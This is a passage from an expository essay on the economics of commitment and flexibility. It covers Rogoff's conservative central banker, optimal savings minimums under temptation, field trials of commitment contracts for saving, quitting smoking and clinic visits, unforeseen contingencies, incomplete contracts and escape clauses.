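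The zero-inflation rule loses nothing by being rigid, because nothing unexpected happens in the example. In a footnote, Kydland and Prescott say that uncertainty is not their central issue, since a policy can state what officials will do for each thing they may observe. Such a rule would be fixed in advance and could still respond to circumstances. But Halac and Yared, who study rules for government budgets, note that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a response to every shock, so some discretion may be best.

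### A central banker who is strict but not too strict

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff weighed the benefit of lower inflation against the harm of responding badly to shocks. He proposed that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and leave the decisions to her rather than bind her to a fixed rule. People who know her views expect less inflation, which keeps inflation lower. But when a large shock hits the economy, she does too little to steady employment.

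Adding a shock to the inflation example shows how the two effects balance. Workers and firms cannot foresee the shock when they agree on wages, but the banker sees it before she acts. The shock moves unemployment up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in fairly calm times and 4 in turbulent ones. The table gives society's average loss for bankers who give inflation different weights.

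| How heavily the banker weighs inflation | No shocks | Shocks of 2 points | Shocks of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As society does | 50.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| 4 times as heavily | 26.6 | 29.3 | 37.4 |
| 9.5 times as heavily | 25.3 | 28.6 | 38.5 |
| She never allows any | 25.0 | 29.0 | 41.0 |

Without shocks, the strictest banker is the best. With shocks of 2 points, the best banker weighs inflation about nine and a half times as heavily as society does, and with shocks of 4 points only about four times as heavily. Rogoff found that with shocks the ideal weight is large but always finite. A banker who is almost as strict as possible allows a trace of inflation on average, which does very little harm, and she can soften every shock a little, which benefits society more than the inflation hurts it.

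A later answer to Rogoff kept the banker's priorities normal and changed her target. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes telling her to aim for the best rate of inflation minus the amount by which discretion would overshoot it. In the example, she would aim for minus 5 per cent. Everybody would expect her to overshoot by 5 points, so average inflation would be zero, and she would still respond to each shock as society would want. The loss would be 27 with shocks of 2 points and 33 with shocks of 4, lower than under any banker in the table. The article finds that this works when unemployment does not carry over from one year to the next.

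The adjusted target corrects the distortion without losing flexibility, but only because the distortion is always 5 points and everybody knows it. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider wage-setters who learn something about the shock before they sign their contracts. The distortion then varies with what they have learned. If no target or contract for the central banker can remove the varying part, it is again better to appoint a banker who is stricter than society.

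### How much to lock away

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider the same question for people who are tempted to spend money they ought to save. In earlier models of temptation, the answer was to remove every later choice. That is right if nothing new will come to light, but a person who has locked up all her money will regret it if her roof leaks.

In their model, a worker divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving, k. Her need to spend, θ, averages 1 and is higher when something like the leaking roof comes up. Beforehand, she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U is her satisfaction from spending and W her satisfaction from saving. When the time comes, she will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 if she is tempted. A β of 0.8 means that she undervalues her savings by a fifth.

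She is also the only one who can observe θ. If an outsider could check the roof, she could sign a contract that released exactly the right sum, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared study the intermediate case, where a paid audit can establish the facts. They find that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause.

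The simplest version has only two levels of need. Suppose θ is 0.8 in an ordinary year and 1.2 in a bad one, and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the amount. With a clear head she would spend 44 per cent of her money in an ordinary year and 55 per cent in a bad one. If β is above about 0.82, she can get exactly this by allowing herself only those two amounts. In an ordinary year she would like to spend a little more than 44 per cent, but she prefers 44 to 55, so she loses nothing by binding herself.

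If β is between 0.67 and 0.82, two options are still best, but she has to allow herself more than 55 per cent in a bad year. Below 0.67 she should allow herself only one amount, because her wish to spend is no longer useful evidence of what she needs. In an ordinary year she would want to spend at least as much as a clear-headed person would in a bad one.

When need can take any value within a range, Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted worker with a need of θ behaves like a clear-headed one with a need of θ/β. Suppose need never exceeds 1.5 and β is 0.8. If her need is above 1.2, she will want to spend as if it were above 1.5, which is more than any real need could justify. Since all the amounts she would choose are too high, there is no reason to let her choose among them, and the rule should hold her to a single amount.

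Like the pharmacist's limit, the minimum is right on average for the cases in which it binds. If need is evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5 and satisfaction is again logarithmic, the minimum for a worker with a β of 0.8 should be 44 per cent, and it will bind in half of all years. With a β of 0.6 it rises to 48 per cent and binds in about six years out of seven. With a β of 0.5 it is 50 per cent and binds every year, so the worker has no choice about how much to save.

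The best rule always includes a minimum, but a minimum alone is optimal if and only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) keeps rising with θ up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here F(θ) is the share of cases in which need is below θ, and f(θ) is the density, which measures how common cases around θ are. When the density is smooth, this means that cases must not thin out too fast as need grows. An even spread of cases always meets this condition. Otherwise, for each 1 per cent increase in need, the density may fall by at most (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent, which is 6 per cent if β is 0.8 and 3 per cent if β is 0.5.

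To see where this condition comes from, suppose the worker bans some amounts in the middle of the permitted range. Everyone who would have chosen one of them must now either move down to the lower edge of the ban and spend less, which is a gain, or move up to the upper edge and spend more, which is a loss. If cases thin out quickly as amounts rise, most of them lie near the lower edge, so the ban does more good than harm and a simple minimum is not the best rule. In some such cases, the best rule even requires a person to waste money in order to make a particular choice.

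The condition is easier to meet when β is close to 1, so simple minimums are most likely to be best for people with modest temptations. Such a person can lock part of her money in an account until later and keep the rest free, though demand for such devices is often low. Amador and colleagues also apply the result to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, where it supports a spending cap, and to children who value leisure more than their parents think wise, where it supports a minimum amount of schooling.

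### Knowing the distortion in advance

Each of these rules requires somebody to estimate beforehand how strong the distortion will be and how likely each circumstance is. Amador and colleagues relax the first requirement by letting the strength of temptation vary from case to case, but the worker still has to know how likely each strength is.

The patient can choose the wrong limit if he misjudges his craving. Suppose he expects a craving of 0.4 and asks for a limit of 0.6, but his craving turns out to be 0.2. His average loss is 0.040, the same as with the whole supply, so the rule has gained him nothing. If he expects 0.2 and asks for a limit of 0.8, but his craving is 0.4, his average loss is 0.088. Either mistake raises his average loss by a little over 0.01 compared with the best limit. But in the second case he still avoids almost half of the 0.160 he would have lost without a rule.

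If the rule-maker misjudges the circumstances, an upper limit can be the wrong kind of rule. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example that can be applied to the patient. The right dose is 0.4 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the craving makes him want 0.1 more. A pharmacist who offers only those two doses gets a perfect result, because the patient settles for 0.4 when he wants 0.5 and for 0.9 when he wants 1. The best upper limit is 0.9, which still lets him take 0.5 when 0.4 is right, for an average loss of 0.005. Jia also considers a rule-maker who knows only the average circumstance and wants the best guarantee however circumstances vary around it. As long as that average is larger than the bias (here, the craving), the best rule is to draw the limit at random, tell the chooser what it is, and let him choose freely below it. Because the limit varies, no circumstance makes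 it fail badly every time.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) assume even less in *Delegation without Priors*. Their rule-maker knows that the right action lies between 0 and 1 but not how likely any value is, so she judges each rule by its worst case. If she can't use random draws, she should allow full discretion when the craving b is at most ½ and otherwise fix the action at ½. Limits no longer help, because any limit that leaves useful freedom still lets the patient take the full b too much on some day. A fixed dose now beats full discretion only when the craving exceeds 0.5, compared with 0.29 when the spread was known.

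Random draws improve the guarantee. For example, if b is ½, the pharmacist could hand out exactly ¼ with a probability of one third, and otherwise let the patient choose any dose between ½ and 1. This would reduce the average loss on the worst kind of day from 0.25 to 0.188. The best scheme always offers a modest standard dose, never offers anything slightly above it, and sometimes adds a range of much higher doses. The patient then takes more than the standard dose only when the pain is bad enough to justify the jump. If the rule-maker knows only the largest value b could have, the same scheme is still best, provided she designs it for that value.

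For mild distortions, the scheme achieves very little. With a b of 0.2, the patient's limit cut the average loss from 0.040 to 0.029 when he knew that all levels of pain were equally likely. Without that knowledge, the best scheme can guarantee only a loss of at most 0.039. This worst-case test is harsh, because the worst case may be rare and a patient with a few months' experience will know more than this rule-maker does. Still, most of the benefit of a mild limit came from knowing the odds.

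Even this cautious rule-maker knows that the right dose lies between 0 and 1. If an injury called for a dose of 2, a limit of 0.8 would lead to a loss of 1.44 that day, about fifty times the limit's average loss.

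## What experiments with commitment contracts found

A limit on painkillers helps the patient only if he can predict his craving fairly well. Economists have tested whether people can make such predictions by offering savers, smokers and patients contracts that restrict their later choices. Most of these contracts offer no other benefit, so a person who expects to keep to her plans anyway has no reason to sign one.

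### Gains on average

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account with a small rural bank in the Philippines. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or total they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so clients got nothing in return for the restriction. The economists surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 accepted. For comparison, some of the other clients got a visit encouraging them to save more in their existing accounts, and the rest heard nothing.

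After a year, clients in the group chosen for the locked account had on average 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more in the bank than those who heard nothing, a gain of 81 per cent on their earlier balances. This average includes clients who turned the account down. The estimate is imprecise, and when Ashraf and colleagues compared this group with clients who only got a visit, they could not distinguish the gain from zero. The share of clients whose savings grew at all was 5.6 percentage points higher in the group chosen for the locked account than in the group that only got a visit. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is better evidence that the lock itself mattered.

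In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman asked smokers on the same island to stake money on quitting. A smoker paid at least 50 pesos into an account, and a bank employee usually came every week to collect more. After six months he took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest. If he failed or stayed away, the bank gave it to charity. Bank staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered the contract to 781 of them, of whom 83 (11 per cent) signed.

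Six months after that test, the bank retested everyone it could find, at a day or two's notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who did not take the test. In the largest wave of the experiment, the testers could not find 36 per cent of them.

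Too few people signed and then quit to account for all of this gain. An increase of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people would mean about 27 extra non-smokers, but only 21 of the 83 who signed passed the later test, and some of those would have quit anyway. Either the offer also helped some of the people who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or part of the measured gain is due to chance. Two of the three researchers had ties to stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts.

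### How many signers kept to their plan

Both trials raised the average, but most people who signed did not do what they had planned. Half of the locked savings accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount, 6 reached it within a year. The others could withdraw their savings only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area, and nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

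Clients also tended to prefer weaker devices. Of the 202 who opened an account, 167 bought a small locked box for their coins. Only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break. Just two agreed to automatic transfers, a stronger device, although many clients said they did not use their ordinary accounts enough for transfers to be useful.

Among the smokers, 66 per cent of those who signed failed the test at six months and lost 277 pesos on average. Those who passed had staked nearly four times as much. Larger stakes may have helped them quit, or the most determined smokers may have paid in more. One woman who worked in a bar passed and got her money back. She told the researchers that, while the contract lasted, the fear of losing her savings had kept her from accepting cigarettes from customers. She began smoking again about a year after she enrolled.

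In *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John (2018) let people choose their own penalty for defaulting on a savings plan. The 913 participants lived in low-income areas of the Philippines and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. All of them drew up a savings plan and got a free ordinary account. A random half could also commit themselves to fixed deposits every week or two, with the penalty going to charity if they defaulted. A quarter could open a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the remaining quarter got no further offer.

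About 27 per cent of people offered the account with fixed deposits accepted it, as did 42 per cent of those offered the locked account. By the date on which people had planned to spend the money, average savings had risen by 429 pesos more among those offered fixed deposits, and by 148 pesos more among those offered the locked account, than among people offered neither. Yet 55 per cent of those who accepted fixed deposits defaulted and paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. In an earlier draft, John (2015) reported that 80 per cent had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

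Nearly all savers either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Misfortune could explain some of the defaults, and a saver who falls ill may be right to stop. But if it explained most of them, people would have dropped out at various points. John suggests that many may have chosen a penalty too small to keep them saving.

Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, found no gain even on average. Their study covered about 1,700 people with high blood pressure, or at high risk of it, in four villages in the Indian state of Punjab. A doctor held a weekly clinic in each village, and a visit cost 30 rupees, roughly an hour's pay for a farm worker. Patients could commit by paying for three visits in advance. Under some contracts, they paid more than the visits cost and got part of the money back each time they came.

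Without a discount, about 14 per cent bought a contract. Among people offered one with fixed terms, 9.5 per cent saw the doctor at least once, compared with 8.9 per cent of those who could only pay for each visit as they made it. Letting patients choose how much to pay in advance made almost no difference. When the researchers halved the price, up to 39 per cent bought a contract, but attendance was no higher than among people who got the discount without a contract. Depending on the type of contract, between 62 and 77 per cent of buyers never came. Six months later, the contracts had made no measurable difference to blood pressure or weight.

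Bai and colleagues used these choices to estimate how strongly patients favoured the present. On average, they valued future benefits at about 37 per cent of their full value when the time came to act, but expected to value them at about 80 per cent. They knew they had this bias but thought it was about a third of its real size. These estimates depend on the researchers' model. In that model, the contracts left patients worse off on average, and slightly larger advance payments would have increased the losses.

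Follow-through varies widely between trials. The table gives five other examples from John's review of the literature.

| What people committed themselves to | Share who signed | Signers who kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing weight, in a commercial bet | Signers only studied | 20% | The stake, 143 dollars on average |
| Paying a future tax refund into a locked account | 37% | 43% | 75 dollars |
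| Never going 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | The stake, 58 dollars on average |
| Staying sober, for payments that depended on it | 49% if signing was free, 32% if it was costly | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |
| Meeting a target for typing in data | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

The typists did far better than anyone else. John points out that they chose cautious targets but could not choose the penalty, which was large. The savers in her own experiment chose their penalties as well as their targets, and most chose the minimum penalty.

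### Knowing the weakness and still refusing

Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered a contract took one, although 72 per cent of them wanted to quit at some point in their lives. John's theoretical model shows why a person who knows her self-control is weak may be right to refuse a contract.

Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos a month and wants a sewing machine that costs 1,800 and is worth 1,900 to her. To buy it next month, she has to save 800 this month. Each month there is a 30 per cent chance that she will lose her income and have to give up the plan. If her income arrives next month, she will be 900 better off that month for having saved. If it doesn't, she will have the 800 to live on. On average, saving 800 now is worth 870 next month.

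When she is paid, however, she values next month's benefits less than this month's. If she values them at 0.8 of their worth, the 870 counts for only 696, so she spends the 800. A penalty of 104 for not saving would be just enough to stop her, but she would also have to pay it if she lost her income this month, which costs her 31 pesos on average. The machine is worth 100 more than its price, and she gets it only if both months go well, so the plan gains her 49 pesos on average before the penalty. That is more than the 31 she expects to lose, so she should sign.

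A woman with a more severe problem, who values next month at 0.6, would need a penalty of 278 pesos. The risk of paying it after losing her income would cost her 83 pesos on average, more than she could gain. She should refuse the contract, although she needs help more than the first woman does. The table adds two women with the same problem who underestimate it.

| Her real weight on next month | The weight she expects | What she does | Average result of the offer |
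|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Signs with a penalty of 104 and saves | Gains 18 pesos |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Refuses | No change |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Signs with a penalty of 104, then spends the money | Loses 104 pesos |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | Refuses, sure that she will save without help | No change |

The offer harms only the woman who understands part of her problem. If the bank set a minimum penalty of 150, she would still sign and would lose 150 instead of 104. A minimum of 300 would deter her, but it would also deter the first woman, who benefits from a small penalty.

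John cites the economist David Laibson for the point that people who overestimate their future income or attention, like those who overestimate their self-control, may sign contracts they would do better to refuse.

### What a signature reveals

If people may refuse a contract whether or not they understand their own self-control, it is hard to tell from their choice how well they know themselves. Ashraf and colleagues asked their clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, though the evidence is fairly weak. For men the difference was under 5 points and could easily be chance. Giné and colleagues found that smokers who already avoided places that made them want to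 smoke were more likely to sign, but this link weakened after the researchers accounted for other differences between smokers. Both results suggest that people who sign have some idea of their weakness.

John measured people's self-knowledge by combining the same kind of inconsistency in their choices with how much temptation they said they felt. Among people whose choices were equally inconsistent, those more aware of it were less likely to sign a contract. Those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Her model predicts this, because people who know how strong a penalty they need are more likely to find it too risky.

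Some people may sign commitment contracts for reasons that have little to do with self-control. Suppose a gym offered its members one contract to exercise more and another to exercise less. A member who signed both could hardly be trying to overcome laziness. She might have misunderstood the terms or signed without much thought.

People also want commitment devices more when others can see what they choose (Exley and Naecker, 2017, *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*). A smoker talking to a bank employee in the street may sign partly to look serious about quitting. A saver may want a lock to keep relatives away from her money, which is sensible but unrelated to her own impulses. Ashraf and colleagues could not rule out this motive, although single women seemed, if anything, more likely than married women to open the account.

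### Selling the right to the penalty

The smokers who failed forfeited their deposits to charity and got nothing for the risk they had taken. In *Compensating Commitments*, Abramowicz and Ayres (2010) propose that the person making the commitment sell the right to collect the penalty, an arrangement they call a compensating commitment bond. Ayres co-founded stickK.com, which does not offer such bonds.

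In their example, a woman wants to lose thirty pounds in a year. She has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding without a contract and a 40 per cent chance if she stakes 10,000 dollars. Under an ordinary contract she would lose 6,000 dollars on average, a high price for an extra 30 percentage points. She could instead sell a bond that pays the investor 10,000 dollars if she fails. Since she has a 60 per cent chance of failing, an investor should be willing to pay her nearly 6,000 dollars for it now. She still loses 10,000 dollars if she fails, so her incentive is unchanged, but her average loss is close to nothing.

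The payment can also come at the end. She could agree to pay 4,000 dollars if she fails and receive 6,000 if she succeeds. The difference is still 10,000 dollars, and the bet is still fair. Abramowicz and Ayres suggest auctioning the bonds, because she could learn from the bids what other people think of her chances. She could even name the probability of success she wants and let the bidding determine how large the penalty has to be. They also suggest that a treasury could promise bondholders a dollar for every dollar of budget deficit, with the proceeds from the bonds offsetting the expected cost.

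A bond would especially help people like John's defaulters, because they would no longer bear the whole cost of misjudging themselves. Suppose the dieter thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of success, but the investors correctly put it at 40 per cent. They still pay her about 6,000 dollars, so her average loss is small despite her mistake.

This works only if the investors know as much about her chances as she does. Someone privately certain of losing the weight would sell bonds, collect the money and never have to pay. Investors who feared this would offer less, so an honest seller with average chances would get a poor price. A buyer would also profit if she failed, which gives him a reason to tempt her to overeat. The proposal is a design worked out with examples, and the other trials described here tested only contracts without compensation.

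### From individuals to organisations

The contracts helped some people, but many others chose one they then failed to keep. None of these trials involved an organisation, where the people who make a commitment are often different from the people who must keep it. John's saver made the plan, felt the temptation and paid the fine herself. A company's board may adopt a rule that only the next chief executive will find inconvenient, and shareholders may pay the penalty for breaking it.

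The reasons for breaking a commitment may also differ. The smokers and savers had trouble giving up something now for a benefit later. A company may break its rule because a competitor has overtaken it, even though its managers care about the future as much as they did when they wrote the rule. That kind of pressure is closer to the strategic problem Alice faced with Bob, and estimates of how strongly people favour the present are of little use for understanding it.

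Compliance was also unusually easy to check in these experiments. A urine test strip shows within minutes whether someone has been smoking, and a bank can see a missed deposit in its records. A company's promises often need more interpretation, and the company itself may decide whether it has kept them.

Organisations have some advantages over John's savers, most of whom had little experience of banks and none of this kind of contract. An organisation can keep records of past lapses, consult specialists before it chooses a penalty and give someone the job of objecting. But like her savers, an organisation that writes its own rule usually sets the penalty for breaking it. It may set the penalty too low because it overestimates its resolve, or because it mainly wants others to see that it has made a promise.

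## Situations the rule did not foresee

The Philippine bank allowed early withdrawals from a locked account on three grounds, and a house fire was not one of them. The bank may have considered fires, judged them rare and accepted that a few clients would suffer. It may have considered fires along with floods, thefts, lawsuits and failed harvests, and decided that nobody would read a contract that covered them all. Or the drafters may never have thought of fire. Only in this last case is the fire an unforeseen contingency, which is a situation that a rule's drafters did not imagine, as distinct from one they imagined and thought unlikely.

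A rule-maker can weigh a risk against the weakness she wants to guard against only if she has estimated that risk. She therefore needs some other way to prepare for situations she never imagined.

### A friend is not a rope

Jeremy Waldron describes a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend and then wants them back because his child has fallen ill. The drinker had expected to want the keys for a bad reason, but now he has a good one. A physical restraint such as a rope would hold him whatever his reason, whereas the friend has to consider how much he has drunk, how sick the child is and whether a taxi could come in time.

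Rothwell replies that a precommitment that turns out badly is still a precommitment, so the drinker bound himself that evening even if the friend refuses and the child gets worse. That seems right about what precommitment is, since Elster's criteria concern what a person does and why, not the outcome. But it doesn't help the drinker decide, at seven o'clock, whom to give the keys to and what to tell him. A sensible friend is more useful to him than a rope if something comes up that neither of them foresaw, but less useful if the friend is easily persuaded to give the keys back.

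Waldron also objects to courts that strike down laws, because judges must use their own judgment as the friend does. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher Kis reconstructs the argument as a contrast between judges and Ulysses' crew. The crew had exact orders and carried them out as if they were parts of his own body. Judges must interpret abstract principles before applying them to a disputed law, so they are not simply executing anyone's instructions. Kis accepts the contrast but rejects the conclusion, because voters don't give their elected representatives exact orders either, and Waldron does not think parliaments are incompatible with self-government. Kis argues that Ulysses needed some way to control his crew, and that exact orders are only one way.

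They also work worst when something unexpected happens. If the ship had caught fire within earshot of the Sirens, the crew's orders would have kept Ulysses tied to the mast. He could not have explained the problem to the men because they had wax in their ears, and they had promised to tie him tighter if he begged.

### What it means not to think of something

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) explain in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* why it is a mistake to treat an unimagined event as one to which people gave a probability of zero. In one of their examples, a person can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 to her if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, while saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The investment is worth 10 in any weather, but she loses 100 if there is a revolution. If she never thinks about revolutions,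 she invests.

Suppose somebody then remarks that there might or might not be a revolution in Haiti. The remark is true whatever happens, so it contains no information. A person who had already considered a revolution and ruled it out would ignore the remark. But this investor had not considered one and may now change her mind. If rain is as likely as not, even a 5 per cent chance of revolution would make the umbrella the better buy.

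Dekel and colleagues also distinguish the unforeseen from the unimaginable. The parties to a contract could usually have thought of the event if they had taken longer. Tirole (2008) argues in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* that thinking about contingencies takes effort, and that people who want to save effort rely on rules of thumb and leave their contracts incomplete. The people who write a rule therefore partly choose how much it fails to foresee. A committee that works on a rule for a month will leave fewer gaps than one that spends an afternoon on it, although neither can know how many remain.

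Many gaps in foresight do no harm. A commuter choosing a route to work doesn't need to think about ambulances or building sites if she knows roughly how long each route takes.

Economists have found it hard to model a person who has not thought of something. The standard model lists the possible states of the world and describes what the person knows in each. This works for ordinary ignorance. A basketball fan who doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento in the 1996–97 season knows that he doesn't know, because he can go through every pair of teams in the league. But if the league is about to open a franchise in Toulouse and the idea has never occurred to him, he is unaware that there is anything he doesn't know about it.

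Dekel and colleagues proved that standard models have no room for this fan. They assume three things about being unaware of something:

- A person who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- He does not know the thing, and does not know that he does not know it.
- He never knows that he is unaware of that particular thing.

Standard models also assume that people know whatever is true in every possible state. If the fan is unaware of the Toulouse franchise, then by the first assumption he is also unaware of his unawareness. By the second, he therefore does not know that he does not know of his unawareness. But by the third, it is true in every possible state that he does not know of it, so the standard models imply that he does know that he does not know of it, which is a contradiction.

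They suggest the problem is that the same list of states describes both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. To model someone who has missed a possibility, an economist has to give him a shorter list than her own. The pharmacist's calculations have the same limitation, since he and his patient share a single scale of doses.

### Wanting options without knowing why

A person can prepare for things she has not imagined by keeping some options open. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 how the wish to keep options open appears in people's choices, and in 1992 he reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain his idea using the example of a dinner.

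Suppose a woman must decide now which menu she will order from on a night several months away. If she knew she would want fish, a menu with only fish would suit her perfectly. If she instead prefers a menu with both fish and lamb to one with only fish and to one with only lamb, she must be unsure what she will want. Her preference shows this even though she has not named any circumstance in which she would order the lamb.

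Kreps proved that, under mild conditions, someone with such preferences acts as if she had in mind a list of tastes she might have on the night. The value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s),

where s is one of the possible tastes, b is a dish on the menu, and U(b, s) is how much she would enjoy that dish with that taste. For each taste she takes the best dish on the menu, and then she adds up the results. Suppose there are two possible tastes. With the first, she would enjoy fish at 3 and lamb at 1, and with the second, fish at 1 and lamb at 2. The fish menu is worth 4, the lamb menu 3, and the menu with both dishes 5. Having lamb as well as fish is therefore worth 1 to her.

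The list contains her possible tastes, not the events that might cause them. A heatwave or a bad oyster the week before could put her off fish, and she need not have foreseen either. Dekel and colleagues say that this kind of construction replaces unforeseen events with foreseen payoffs.

Kreps assumed that an extra option never makes anyone worse off, which rules out temptation. Dekel and colleagues dropped this assumption, partly because of Gul and Pesendorfer's work on people who would pay to have an option removed. In Dekel and colleagues' model, a person may want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others, and which she wants in each can be inferred from her choices between menus.

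To get this result they had to add lotteries to the menus, because choices among ordinary menus do not identify a single list of tastes. For example, a diner choosing among menus drawn from three dishes might always prefer the longer menu. She might have in mind three possible tastes, each with a different favourite dish and no preference between the other two. Or each taste might rank the dishes first, second and third. Both lists fit all her choices. But if her menu has the first dish and a coin toss between the second and third, adding a coin toss between the first and second gains her nothing with the first list and something with one of the strict rankings.

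A saver deciding whether to bind herself may not know what she would need money for, but she can still ask how much interest she would give up to keep a tenth of her savings within reach, and how much to put the rest out of reach. She can then weigh flexibility against commitment without listing possible emergencies.

Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that if she can foresee every way she might feel, it is doubtful whether anything is truly unforeseen for her. They remain agnostic about this, and allow that she may only behave as if she had a list of those feelings. Her answers also reflect how uncertain she feels, which may have little to do with what will happen. An anxious saver will pay too much for flexibility, and one with little imagination will pay too little.

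### Contracts that leave things out

Many important documents mention almost no contingencies. The American State Department is charged with "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", which gives its officials little guidance on what to do in a particular situation. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists three reasons that economists give for such gaps. The parties may be unable to say in advance what will happen. They may foresee every possibility but find it too costly to write them all down. Or a court may be unable to verify afterwards which of the events in the contract occurred.

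Tirole agrees that people don't think everything through, and gives the example that he agreed to lecture on the subject before working out what the lecture would be like. But he thinks economists are too quick to explain incomplete contracts by unforeseen contingencies. The parties in their models choose the contract with the highest expected payoff, so they must at least know what the payoffs could be. Parties who know that much may be unable to describe an event in advance, but the event is not unforeseen.

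The difference matters because a contract can deal with events that nobody can describe. Suppose a firm hires a laboratory to invent something that would be worth 100 to the firm. They can't describe the invention beforehand, since the laboratory has yet to discover it. But the contract can require the laboratory to describe a technique once it has one, and let the firm either buy it for 70 or reject it and pay nothing. The firm will buy the technique if it is worth 100 and reject it if it is worthless. The laboratory gets 70 for succeeding and nothing for failing, just as it would if the contract had described the invention.

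This works only if the two sides can precommit not to renegotiate. Otherwise, the firm can turn down a good technique as if the laboratory had found nothing. Both sides would still gain from a sale, so they bargain. Tirole assumes that they split the gain equally, so the firm pays 50. The laboratory can foresee this, so the promise of 70 gives it no more reason to work hard than a promise of 50. Tirole shows that cleverer contracts can hold the laboratory's share below half, but none can raise it above half.

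Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, conclude more generally that parties who have difficulty describing future events, or even foreseeing them, can still write the best contract if they can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses. The drinker, for instance, would not have to list illnesses and burglaries for his friend if he could say how much must be at stake before he should get his keys back.

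The proviso is demanding, however, because a truly unforeseen event may bring gains or losses on a scale that nobody considered. Dekel and colleagues add that if people only behave as if they had a list of possible payoffs in mind, the kind of contract Maskin and Tirole rely on does not seem to be available to them.

### Deciding what the rule means afterwards

Another way to deal with cases that nobody can list in advance is to leave part of a law's content undecided until they arise. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a judge sets afterwards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow treats this distinction as separate from how detailed a law is, so a speed limit that varied with the weather, the vehicle and the time of day would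 still be a rule.

Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost people more to interpret and judges more to apply. Suppose a rule for some situation costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply each time, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The rule is cheaper only if the situation comes up more than 100 times. For something that happens twice in a century, a standard is cheaper even if somebody foresees the situation. A standard can also cover situations that nobody foresaw. Dekel and colleagues note that lawmakers leave constitutions vague on purpose so that later generations can adapt them.

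Standards pose an extra problem for people who want to bind themselves. In an ordinary traffic case, a judge applies the standard to someone else's driving. But a drinker who resolves not to drive "if it would be unwise" must decide what is unwise after he has been drinking, when his judgment is least reliable. The same words work much better as an instruction to a sober friend. Much therefore depends on who applies the standard and whether that person's judgment is under the same pressure as the drinker's.

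### Paying to depart from a rule

Many real rules are fixed in ordinary times but allow some freedom in exceptional ones. Governments on the gold standard could suspend it in a crisis, and those with fixed exchange rates have sometimes changed them despite an agreement, as Obstfeld (1991) points out in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. An escape clause allows this, either in stated circumstances or in return for a stated penalty.

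In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1989) argue that officials who don't fully understand how the economy works or how likely various shocks are should combine discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can verify. Some shocks are so rare that it would be harmful to wait until officials had formally learned the best response, and a rule that covered them in advance would be mostly guesswork. But full discretion would bring back the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

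The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government appoint a strict central banker, as Rogoff recommended, but keep the power to override her at some loss to itself. If a shock is small, overriding her is not worth the loss, so she acts independently. If it is large, the government would override her unless she did more to steady employment. Knowing this, she does more. Lohmann showed that if the government can choose both the banker's priorities and the size of the loss, this arrangement is better than an independent strict banker or one who shares society's priorities.

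An escape clause isn't always an improvement. Suppose a town council has bound itself not to touch its reserve fund. An emergency comes one year in twenty, and the town loses 40 if the fund stays shut. In ordinary years the rule does no harm. Without it, the council would use the fund properly in emergencies but waste 1 in every ordinary year. An escape clause lets the council open the fund after a referendum, which costs 4.

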